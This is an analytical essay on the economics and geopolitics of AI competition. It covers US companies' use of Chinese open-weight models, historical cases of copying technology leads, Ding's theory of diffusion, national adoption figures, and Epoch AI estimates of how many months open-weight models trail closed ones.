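Some American companies have started using Chinese open-weight models, which they don't have to buy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated three of these companies, Airbnb, DoorDash (a delivery company) and Anysphere (which makes the programming tool Cursor). The three use the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

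Airbnb's case shows that a developer may earn little when another company uses its models. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, according to the committees, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so their report doesn't show how common this is.

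The companies that sell closed models have grown rapidly over the same period. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone.

Both can grow partly because tokens and dollars measure different things. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. If open models processed two-thirds of all tokens at a tenth of the price, they would account for only a sixth of spending. Much of that money would go to the companies that run the models, since anyone can download them. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

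Customers also use open and closed models for different work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that customers tend to use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work. A bank might pay a high price for a model that finds a serious error in its software, and use a free one to sort its mail. Lower prices alone persuade surprisingly few customers to switch. In Demirer and colleagues' data, which run to late 2025, open models never held more than 30% of tokens for long, despite the 90% discount. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, an essay on their results, concludes that buyers care about far more than intelligence.

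Customers also spend much of what they save on better models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when prices fall by 10%, use rises by only slightly more than 10% in the short run, so price cuts alone would leave revenue almost flat. But buyers also move to stronger models. During 2025, the token-weighted median intelligence of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the study's scale, according to a passage from its 2026 journal version quoted in the German newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

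This arrangement lasts only as long as valuable work needs the strongest model. The 30% limit no longer holds on OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models alone had a share of more than 60% in July 2026. In Ramp's data, spending on OpenAI's tokens rose by 2.1% in October and spending on Anthropic's by 0.5%. Customer service is one of the few areas growing fast, from 0.8% of AI spending in June to 13.3% in October, and Airbnb uses Qwen for it. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Many of these businesses are technology companies with the engineers to move work to an open model if the savings are large enough.

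Cheap competition also depends on continued funding. The House committees report that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Airbnb could keep running the versions of Qwen it already has, but it might have to pay for the next one or do without it.

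## The view that copying wears down every lead

A company that keeps its models private can still lose its lead if rivals learn to match them. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that rivals now do this within months, so no country should plan on staying ahead. He opposes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the policy of dropping safety rules to let a country's AI companies move faster. Its supporters expect to win first and write the rules afterwards from a position of strength, which only works if moving faster now produces a lasting lead.

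### The evidence from American and Chinese models

Abiri takes his main figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and its AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese ones.

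Abiri's main explanation is that better methods keep making existing capabilities cheaper. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. Developers also publish much of their work. About 66% of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) released in 2023 were open, up from 44% a year earlier. Researchers who change jobs take their general skill and experience with them, which trade-secret law doesn't prevent. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had an undergraduate degree from a Chinese university. Abiri adds that American limits on chip sales pushed Chinese developers to do more with less computing power.

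Later figures support his claim that the lead is short. Kimi K3 was only about four months behind the American frontier when it came out. But it still scored about 5 points lower on Epoch AI's index, so the gap in capability hasn't closed. Exams like MMLU probably made the two countries look closer than they were, because once the leader is near full marks, a follower can catch up on the exam and still be well behind on harder work.

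Two of Abiri's other figures need qualifying. He puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, but it was five to one by Segal's figures for May 2025. He also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only $6 million training a model comparable to one from OpenAI, when American competitors were spending about $100 million. He concedes that developing the model probably cost much more. The $6 million covers the final training run of the underlying model and excludes earlier experiments.

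### What a short lead means for regulation

Abiri concludes that countries that give up safety rules for speed are accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits". If an American company skips safety checks and builds a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a rival may have a similar model a few months later. The United States would then face the danger from both models and would no longer have the lead. He therefore thinks that even a country that cares only about its own security should have stronger regulation.

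He also argues that well-designed rules cause less delay than companies claim. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced company fees and other reforms. These examples show that a regulator can work faster than it used to, but not that a regulated company moves as fast as an unregulated one.

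China regulates its developers too, and Abiri reports that a security assessment there held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. That is a good reply to the claim that regulation would burden only American companies. But a six-month review would also use up a four-month lead, so a short lead doesn't by itself make delay harmless. Abiri's argument also depends on a few months' lead being worth little, and he accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits, which Bostrom and Kokotajlo think it might.

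### What happened to first movers in older industries

In 1981, the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first study of how much time and money companies need to copy one another's products. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the American Northeast. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the companies that invented them estimated what a copy would take. The researchers counted every cost from the first applied research to the launch, including the factory and any work needed to get around a patent. On average, copying cost about 65% as much as the original work and took about 70% as long.

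If a company spent $10 million and five years on a product, a typical copier would need $6.5 million and three and a half years. If the copier started on the day of the launch, the first company would have the market to itself for those three and a half years. The lead is shorter for products that take less time to develop. At the same ratio, an AI model that took one year to develop would stay ahead for a little over eight months.

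The products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of the original's cost. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to know-how that the first company had gained from making similar products and that wasn't revealed in its patents. Patents gave only modest protection. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%.

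A later survey cited by the economist F. M. Scherer also found that copying is rarely cheap. In 86% of the industries surveyed, duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half as much as the original research and development. Scherer notes that copying a new airliner may cost as much and take as long as developing the original.

Competitors have nonetheless become much quicker to enter new markets. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long the first competitors took to enter after the launch of each of 46 major innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. Copying therefore sped up long before modern AI. But when a competitor enters, only the monopoly ends, and the first company may still have the better product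 and most of the customers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied how the first companies in a market fared over the long run. Earlier studies had found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets on average, but those studies left out pioneers that had failed and relied on companies to say whether they had been early. In one widely used database, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books, many written when each market was new. They found, for example, that a beer called Trommer's Red Letter was on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which an earlier study had identified as the first light beer.

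Across 36 kinds of product, 47% of the pioneers had failed and only 11% still led their markets. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting the failures as zero. In markets that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for five years. These results are more striking because Golder and Tellis deliberately included some markets with famous, successful pioneers.

The companies that led when the market began to grow quickly did best. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and five years after in the postwar markets. Only 8% of these early leaders failed, and 53% still led when Golder and Tellis did their study. Kellogg, for example, entered the cereal market in 1906, 43 years after the first brand, and was still the leader. Golder and Tellis attribute this success to a willingness to spend heavily on building the market.

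Their results support two of the views in this debate. Being first gave little lasting protection, as Abiri would expect. But the followers that replaced the pioneers often led for decades, which fits the view that a few wealthy companies will control AI. The study measures market share, not profit, so the owners of a pioneer that left the market after five profitable years may have been content.

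Many successful followers did more than copy. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, point out that Gillette overtook Star, the first safety razor, by continuing to innovate. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 kinds of product, finds that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where newer technology gave later entrants a larger advantage, and that they also did worse where buyers cared more about quality. This suggests that an AI pioneer should be in a weak position, since AI models improve quickly and many buyers want the best one. However, a manufacturer may be stuck with an old factory, while OpenAI can train its next model with the latest methods just as a newcomer can.

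### How the Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and 49 months later, on 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its own. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. As late as July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

Spies were part of the reason for the surprise. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. In this design, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The American government also helped by publishing the Smyth Report in August 1945, which explained in general terms how bomb material had been made successfully. Historians usually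 estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so without it the American monopoly would probably have lasted five or six years instead of four.

Fuchs could hand over a design, but the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium. It needed uranium mines, very pure graphite, reactors to turn uranium into plutonium, and a chemical plant to separate the two. Soviet scientists started a small experimental reactor in December 1946 and a production reactor in the Urals in June 1948. They had to shut down the production reactor for about two months in early 1949 because its tubes had corroded. The programme used hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them prisoners. Uranium was so scarce at first that Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, thought the roughly 100 tonnes that Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year. The lower estimate of the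 time saved by all the espionage is also about a year.

The Soviet Union also had physicists who could use what the spies sent. They checked it with their own calculations and experiments, partly because their leaders feared the Americans had planted false information. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful.

Britain learned many of the same secrets legally by sending scientists to Los Alamos. Knowing how to build a bomb was clearly valuable, but Britain didn't test one until October 1952, after the Soviet Union, which had put far more money and labour into its programme.

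A lead can end quickly without control spreading widely, as happened with nuclear weapons. The American monopoly lasted four years, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test. Treaties and political pressure are part of the reason, as is the difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Why stealth fighters were harder to copy than battleships

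In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy because they are much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom, an American fighter from 1958, had 1,000 lines of software code, while the F-35 has 5.6 million. Components can also interfere with one another, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

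Gilli and Gilli compare Germany before the First World War with China today. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany had been designing advanced warships for little more than a decade, and Admiral Tirpitz, the head of its navy, had obstructed research on the turbines that the new ships needed. Germany still caught up in three to five years. German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines by 1910 or 1911, and Krupp used its knowledge of steel to make six-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as eight-inch British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets.

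China began work in the late 1990s on a rival to the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China had advantages that Germany had lacked. Its economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88% for Germany's between 1890 and 1916, and it could buy foreign technology and steal designs over the internet. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged that China's stealth aircraft was still inferior to the F-22 after about twenty years of work. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) adds that China was behind in jet engines and aerospace software. Even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine.

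The comparison ends in 2018, and China has made progress since then. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and China has now built hundreds. In December 2024 it flew two new tailless stealth aircraft. Outsiders can't say with confidence how these aircraft compare with American ones, but complexity seems to have given the United States a temporary lead of a decade or more.

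Countries can also buy weapons instead of copying them. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) finds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which even great powers buy advanced technology. It also points out that governments restrict exports because technical barriers alone aren't enough to prevent copying. If a stealth fighter were impossible to reproduce, the United States could worry much less about who saw its parts.

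### Skill, precision and suppliers

The Dreadnought and the atomic bomb spread within five years, but the stealth fighter took much longer. One reason is that some skills can't be written down like a formula or the dimensions of a part. They come only from practice, and even the people who have them can't fully explain them. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Gilli and Gilli give the example of Fogbank, a material in American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s but kept few records, and by the time the country needed more, nearly all the staff who knew how to make it had left or retired. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

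Tacit knowledge is harder to steal when it is divided among a large team. Fuchs understood enough of the plutonium bomb to describe the whole design. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could reveal only a small part of what they knew.

Someone who steals an AI model's weights can use the model without the skill of the people who trained it. Developing the next model does take experience, but AI researchers change employers often and take some of that experience with them. Engineers who know how to build American stealth aircraft can't take a job with a Chinese manufacturer so easily.

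The need for precision manufacturing slows copying even when the copier has the instructions. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. In another of Gilli and Gilli's examples, a spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union find out how the United States made quiet propellers for its submarines. The Soviet Union couldn't use the information at first because its milling machines weren't accurate enough.

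In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union better milling machines and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied their controls, in breach of Western export rules. Germany had similar help with its battleships from two British companies. One built a turbine plant in Germany, and the other sold the German navy a rangefinder to test against its own. After 1945 the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found enough in Central Asia and eastern Europe.

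In each case, the follower needed only one willing seller or one other source. A country that wants to make the most advanced AI chips has a harder task, because only one company makes the machines that print their finest circuits. If that company won't sell, the country has to develop the necessary precision and tacit knowledge itself.

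## The view that wide use matters more than invention

A country can gain from a technology it neither invented nor copied, because it can buy it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that technological revolutions have favoured the countries that used new technology most widely. Being the first to introduce it mattered much less, according to a summary of the book by his university's Elliott School.

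The case that wide use matters more than invention is strongest if adopting AI takes a long time. Suppose one country has the best AI models today and needs ten years to reorganise its economy around them. A rival gets equally good models four months later but needs only nine years, so it finishes eight months earlier. If the leader needed only one year and the rival again took 10% less time, the leader would finish almost three months ahead.

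### Ding's theory

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving and have uses in most industries. Ding thinks the largest gains from them come decades after they first appear and from the whole economy, because each industry has to work out for itself how to use them. That work takes many people with ordinary engineering skills, and a handful of great inventors can't replace them. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce such people "skill infrastructure". An older theory holds instead that a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries and taking the profits before others catch up.

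In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) draws the lesson that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI. This claim is about using AI, and two countries could still build nearly all the models that everyone else uses.

### How the United States overtook Britain

One of Ding's cases covers the decades before the First World War. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person rose from about 77% of Britain's in 1870 to 108% in 1913. Germany led in several new science-based industries and made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes, but its output per person in 1913 was only about three-quarters of Britain's.

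Ding attributes much of the American rise to machine tools, which cut metal parts so uniformly that the parts were interchangeable. British engineers had invented some of the most important early ones. American gun makers used such tools to make their parts, and over several decades the method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. In 1862 Congress gave the states land to pay for colleges that taught farming and engineering. Germany's universities were stronger in science, but the American colleges trained engineers for ordinary workshops.

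The United States also had cheap land, plenty of coal and iron, and a very large home market, so the case can't show how much of its rise came from machine tools. Ding's own claim is fairly narrow. In a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said of Britain's earlier rise that the book examines how technology made Britain more productive, on the assumption that technology was the main cause, and doesn't try to give the overall explanation.

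Ding also discusses Japan, which led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s and which many Americans expected to overtake the United States. He argues that it failed to do so because computers spread further through the American economy, which had more people trained to use them. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) instead blames a shortage of new inventions. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production methods. Japan stalled when innovation shifted to software. If Frey is right, a country that is very good at adopting today's AI could still fall behind when the technology changes direction.

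Ding concluded in the book that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI skills across its economy. He applied the theory to their rivalry again in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (December 2025).

### Why organisations may slow AI down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades" (*AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. The last stage can take a very long time. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the delay causes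 obvious problems.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

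The slides also report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, output per hour rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. A later survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming put the share of work hours at 5.7% in August 2025, which would mean a gain of about 1.4% on the same assumption.

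Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast holds even if models keep improving quickly, so a new record on a capability benchmark is not evidence against it. Figures on AI use are a better test of the forecast.

### Which countries use AI

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to that population. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57 and the United States 3.62, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, 1% more output per person went with 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person.

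India shows why total use can mislead. It was second only to the United States in total use, but more than half of that use was for programming, compared with about a third worldwide. India has many software engineers, and its large technology industry began using AI well before most of its other industries.

These figures cover only Anthropic's users, and the company doesn't offer Claude in China. Claude is also especially popular with programmers. France scored 1.94, about half the American figure. But Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which also covers other companies' products, estimates that 47.8% of working-age people in France used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States.

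Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data from its own software, which it adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%, followed by Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France. None of the five builds models that compete to be the world's best. The United States was 21st and stayed there in the second quarter, when its share rose to 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition. Inventing the best models has been neither necessary for wide use nor enough to guarantee it.

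Microsoft describes a widening gap between the Global North, meaning mostly rich countries, and the Global South:

| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
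| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between richer and poorer countries, measured in percentage points, grew by more than a quarter, but the ratio hardly changed. Adoption in poorer countries is growing at nearly the same percentage rate as in richer ones, from a lower starting point.

China's use of AI is hard to compare with other countries'. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that Microsoft's data are limited for parts of China and leave out AI features inside other software. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the whole population. That is higher than Microsoft's figure for the United States a year later. The two counts use different methods and age groups, so they don't prove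 that China is ahead, but they give little support to Ding's expectation that AI would spread more widely in the United States than in China.

Better models have also increased use directly. Microsoft links South Korea's rapid growth in AI use partly to GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. Use there rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% by the second quarter of 2026. In Japan, use grew by about a third in less than a year as models improved in Japanese. Models developed in one country can evidently remove some of the barriers to adoption in another.

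### How fast the gaps are closing

Anthropic (2026) found in its January report, *Economic primitives*, that Claude use has spread across the United States much faster than earlier technologies did. The report compared each state's usage score in August and November 2025 using the equation Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁^β, where A is the score and β measures how much of a state's gap from the average remains after three months. A β of 1 would mean that states never converge. Anthropic estimated β at about 0.77, which means a state with twice the average use would fall to 1.7 times the average after three months and to 1.3 times after a year. For the important technologies of the twentieth century, β was about 0.99, and the same state would still be at 1.4 times the average after 17 years.

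On those numbers, all states would reach roughly equal use within two to five years. *Learning curves*, the March report from Anthropic (2026), added three more months of data and raised the estimate to five to nine years. That is still much faster than the half-century that earlier technologies took, but the estimate is not firm, since it nearly doubled in three months. Use meanwhile became more concentrated among countries, with the top 20's share of population-adjusted use rising from 45% to 48% between August 2025 and February 2026.

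### How much companies use AI

Estimates of AI use at work vary widely depending on what a survey measures. The US Census Bureau found that 9.7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from 3.7% two years earlier. Yet Appel and colleagues report that 40% of American employees told the polling company Gallup they used AI at work. Both figures can be right, because large firms employ many people and some employees use a chatbot before their employer has adopted one. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025. The Census Bureau also counts smaller firms, so Europe is not necessarily ahead.

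Companies that sell AI report much higher numbers. Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary says that 87% of the companies in the Nikkei 225, Japan's main share index, use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. But only 24.7% of working-age Japanese people used any generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. A company can therefore count as a user while most of its staff work as before. クラウド Watch's *日経225企業の87％がAIエージェント活用、カギは「組織の再設計」* (2026) calls redesigning organisations the key to using agents, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

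Companies' use of AI is nonetheless growing quickly. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) reports that the number of daily users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant has grown more than fivefold. Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers who pay according to use rose by more than 75% in a single quarter. These figures come from Microsoft itself, and they don't measure how much of a company's work Copilot does.

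### Whether agents could speed up their own adoption

Ding's theory assumes that people have to adapt a new technology to each workplace. According to Appel and colleagues, the economist Anton Korinek has pointed out that AI might do this work in place of skilled workers and so speed up its own spread. A small hotel that wanted to connect its bookings to its accounts used to need a programmer. An agent may be able to write the software, test it and show the staff how to use it. If this works widely, a shortage of engineers will hold a country back much less than it did in the age of machine tools.

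Programming gives the best evidence for this idea. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, agents were involved in 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. But programmers are unusually quick to try new tools, and they can often do so without asking anyone. Their work is also already on a computer, in a form agents can read and check.

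Other workplaces are less ready. Appel and colleagues find that complex tasks require a lot of background information, which some firms would have to collect and reorganise at considerable cost. An agent could do part of that work, but it can't give itself permission to read patients' records or take legal responsibility for a mistake. Established companies may take years to settle questions of access and responsibility. New companies could build their work around agents from the start and take customers from the older ones, which would speed up adoption even if no older company changed.

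Skill still seems to matter when people use AI. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about four percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, after allowing for differences in task, model and country. They may have learned from experience, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

Two measures would help show whether agents are speeding up adoption: the share of a company's tasks that agents complete, and the time between a model's release and its routine use in firms without programmers. The number of people who have tried AI can't show this, and work hours become a poor measure when an agent can work while its user is asleep. If Korinek's idea is right, the time to routine use and the advantage of experienced users should both shrink, and places with few engineers should start to catch up. Anthropic's data doesn't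 show countries catching up, but a lack of engineers is only one reason. Another is that about a third of people in the Global South have no internet access, so they couldn't use even a better agent.

### What a country can control if it only uses AI

A country that buys its AI from abroad still decides much about how its people use it. Its government can set rules for AI in hospitals and courts, keep sensitive data in the country and train workers. Its companies can buy from several suppliers and make them compete for business. They can also adapt an open-weight model to the local language and keep running it, as Airbnb can with Qwen.

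The country can't make a foreign company sell it the next model, and it has no say over what that model will refuse to do or when the company raises the price or withdraws an older version. Unlike the machines in Ding's history, a closed AI model runs on computers that its supplier controls, so the supplier can cut off a customer at once. A British lathe in an American workshop would have kept cutting metal even if Britain had stopped exporting lathes.

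The more widely a country uses foreign AI, the more damage it suffers if its access is cut off. A tax office that has reorganised its work around a foreign model would lose far more than one that had only tried it. Frey warns that a few companies dominate AI's main inputs and platforms, and puts Nvidia's share of the specialised chips for training models at about 92% in 2025. A country can keep an open-weight model in reserve, but it would probably need imported chips to run it. The reserve model would also be some months behind the best one, which matters less for processing tax returns than for defending against hackers.

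## How far behind the followers are

A country that keeps an open-weight model in reserve in case a foreign supplier cuts it off needs to know how far that model lags behind the best ones. Researchers' estimates in 2026 range from two to ten months, mainly because they use different tests and count the months differently.

### How to calculate a lag

The simplest measure of the gap, which yaroslavvb uses, is the time from when a closed model first scored at least as high as the follower to the follower's release. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

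A model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out. If no better open-weight model had appeared by late May, Kimi K2.6 would have been six months behind. Epoch AI accounts for this by averaging the lag over every day of a period. yaroslavvb's method counts only release days, so it leaves out the wait for the next model and tends to give shorter lags.

To allow for measurement error, Epoch AI's researchers also recalculate the index many times on random resamples of the test results. If the open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, they count it as having caught up. This rule favors the follower, which can score lower in nine recalculations out of ten and still count as having caught up. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to score higher on the original test results, the average lag for early 2026 rises from four months to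 six.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Researchers can't follow a lag on a single test for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. They can't simply average several tests either, because some are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. The index, which combines 41 tests according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, uses models that took more than one test to work out how hard each test is. The method comes from education, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams.

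Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope, meaning how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together, and publishes C as the model's score. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

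A test's slope affects how large the same gap looks in its scores. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. If a leader is 4 points above a test's difficulty and a follower is 4 points below it, the equation predicts scores of 70% and 30% with ARC-AGI's slope, but 58% and 42% with WeirdML's.

A point on the index also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same gain in ability as going from 115 to 130. New test results also change existing scores. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5. By May 2026 it was less than 3 points below, although neither model had changed.

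### Epoch AI's three estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of three months and about 7 points since January 2023. Seven points is roughly the distance from o3 to GPT-5. For January to May 2026, the estimate was four months and 8 points. The 90% confidence interval for the newer point estimate is 7 to 11, so the gap in points may not have grown.

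The October 2026 estimate covers only cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares closed models with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on a version of the index for security skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-5.4, from March, a score of 157. Two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (165), scored higher than GLM-5.3. By October the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at 171, 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3.

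These estimates don't show a steady widening from three months to seven. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the security version adds 34 tests and that its scaling makes it unsuitable for comparing long-run progress between fields. Some models' scores also come from only a few tests. The lag of six to seven months is measured up to October, but GLM-5.3 was available by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. Closed models first reached its level in April, so in August it was only about four months behind.

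Open-weight models can still be further behind in a particular skill than they are on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test with questions about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag meant missing much of the progress.

### Why public tests make followers look closer

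A developer may train on the questions in a public test by accident, because they are on the internet, or may keep adjusting a model until its score goes up. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability. This can happen at any company, but a newcomer depends more on published scores to get noticed, while an established company also hears from its customers when a model does badly.

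Ihle (2026), who created WeirdML, compared open and closed models on 17 tests. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests, whose questions are not published, and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The study divided each test into score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each level. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

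Private tests may make the gap look somewhat longer than it is. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some developers of closed models have also had partial access to tests that were supposed to be private. These problems would have to be large to explain a difference of four months.

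Trials with real work also suggest that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and writing short reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined work like programming and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with that. Each model attempted each task only once, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the results of the private tests.

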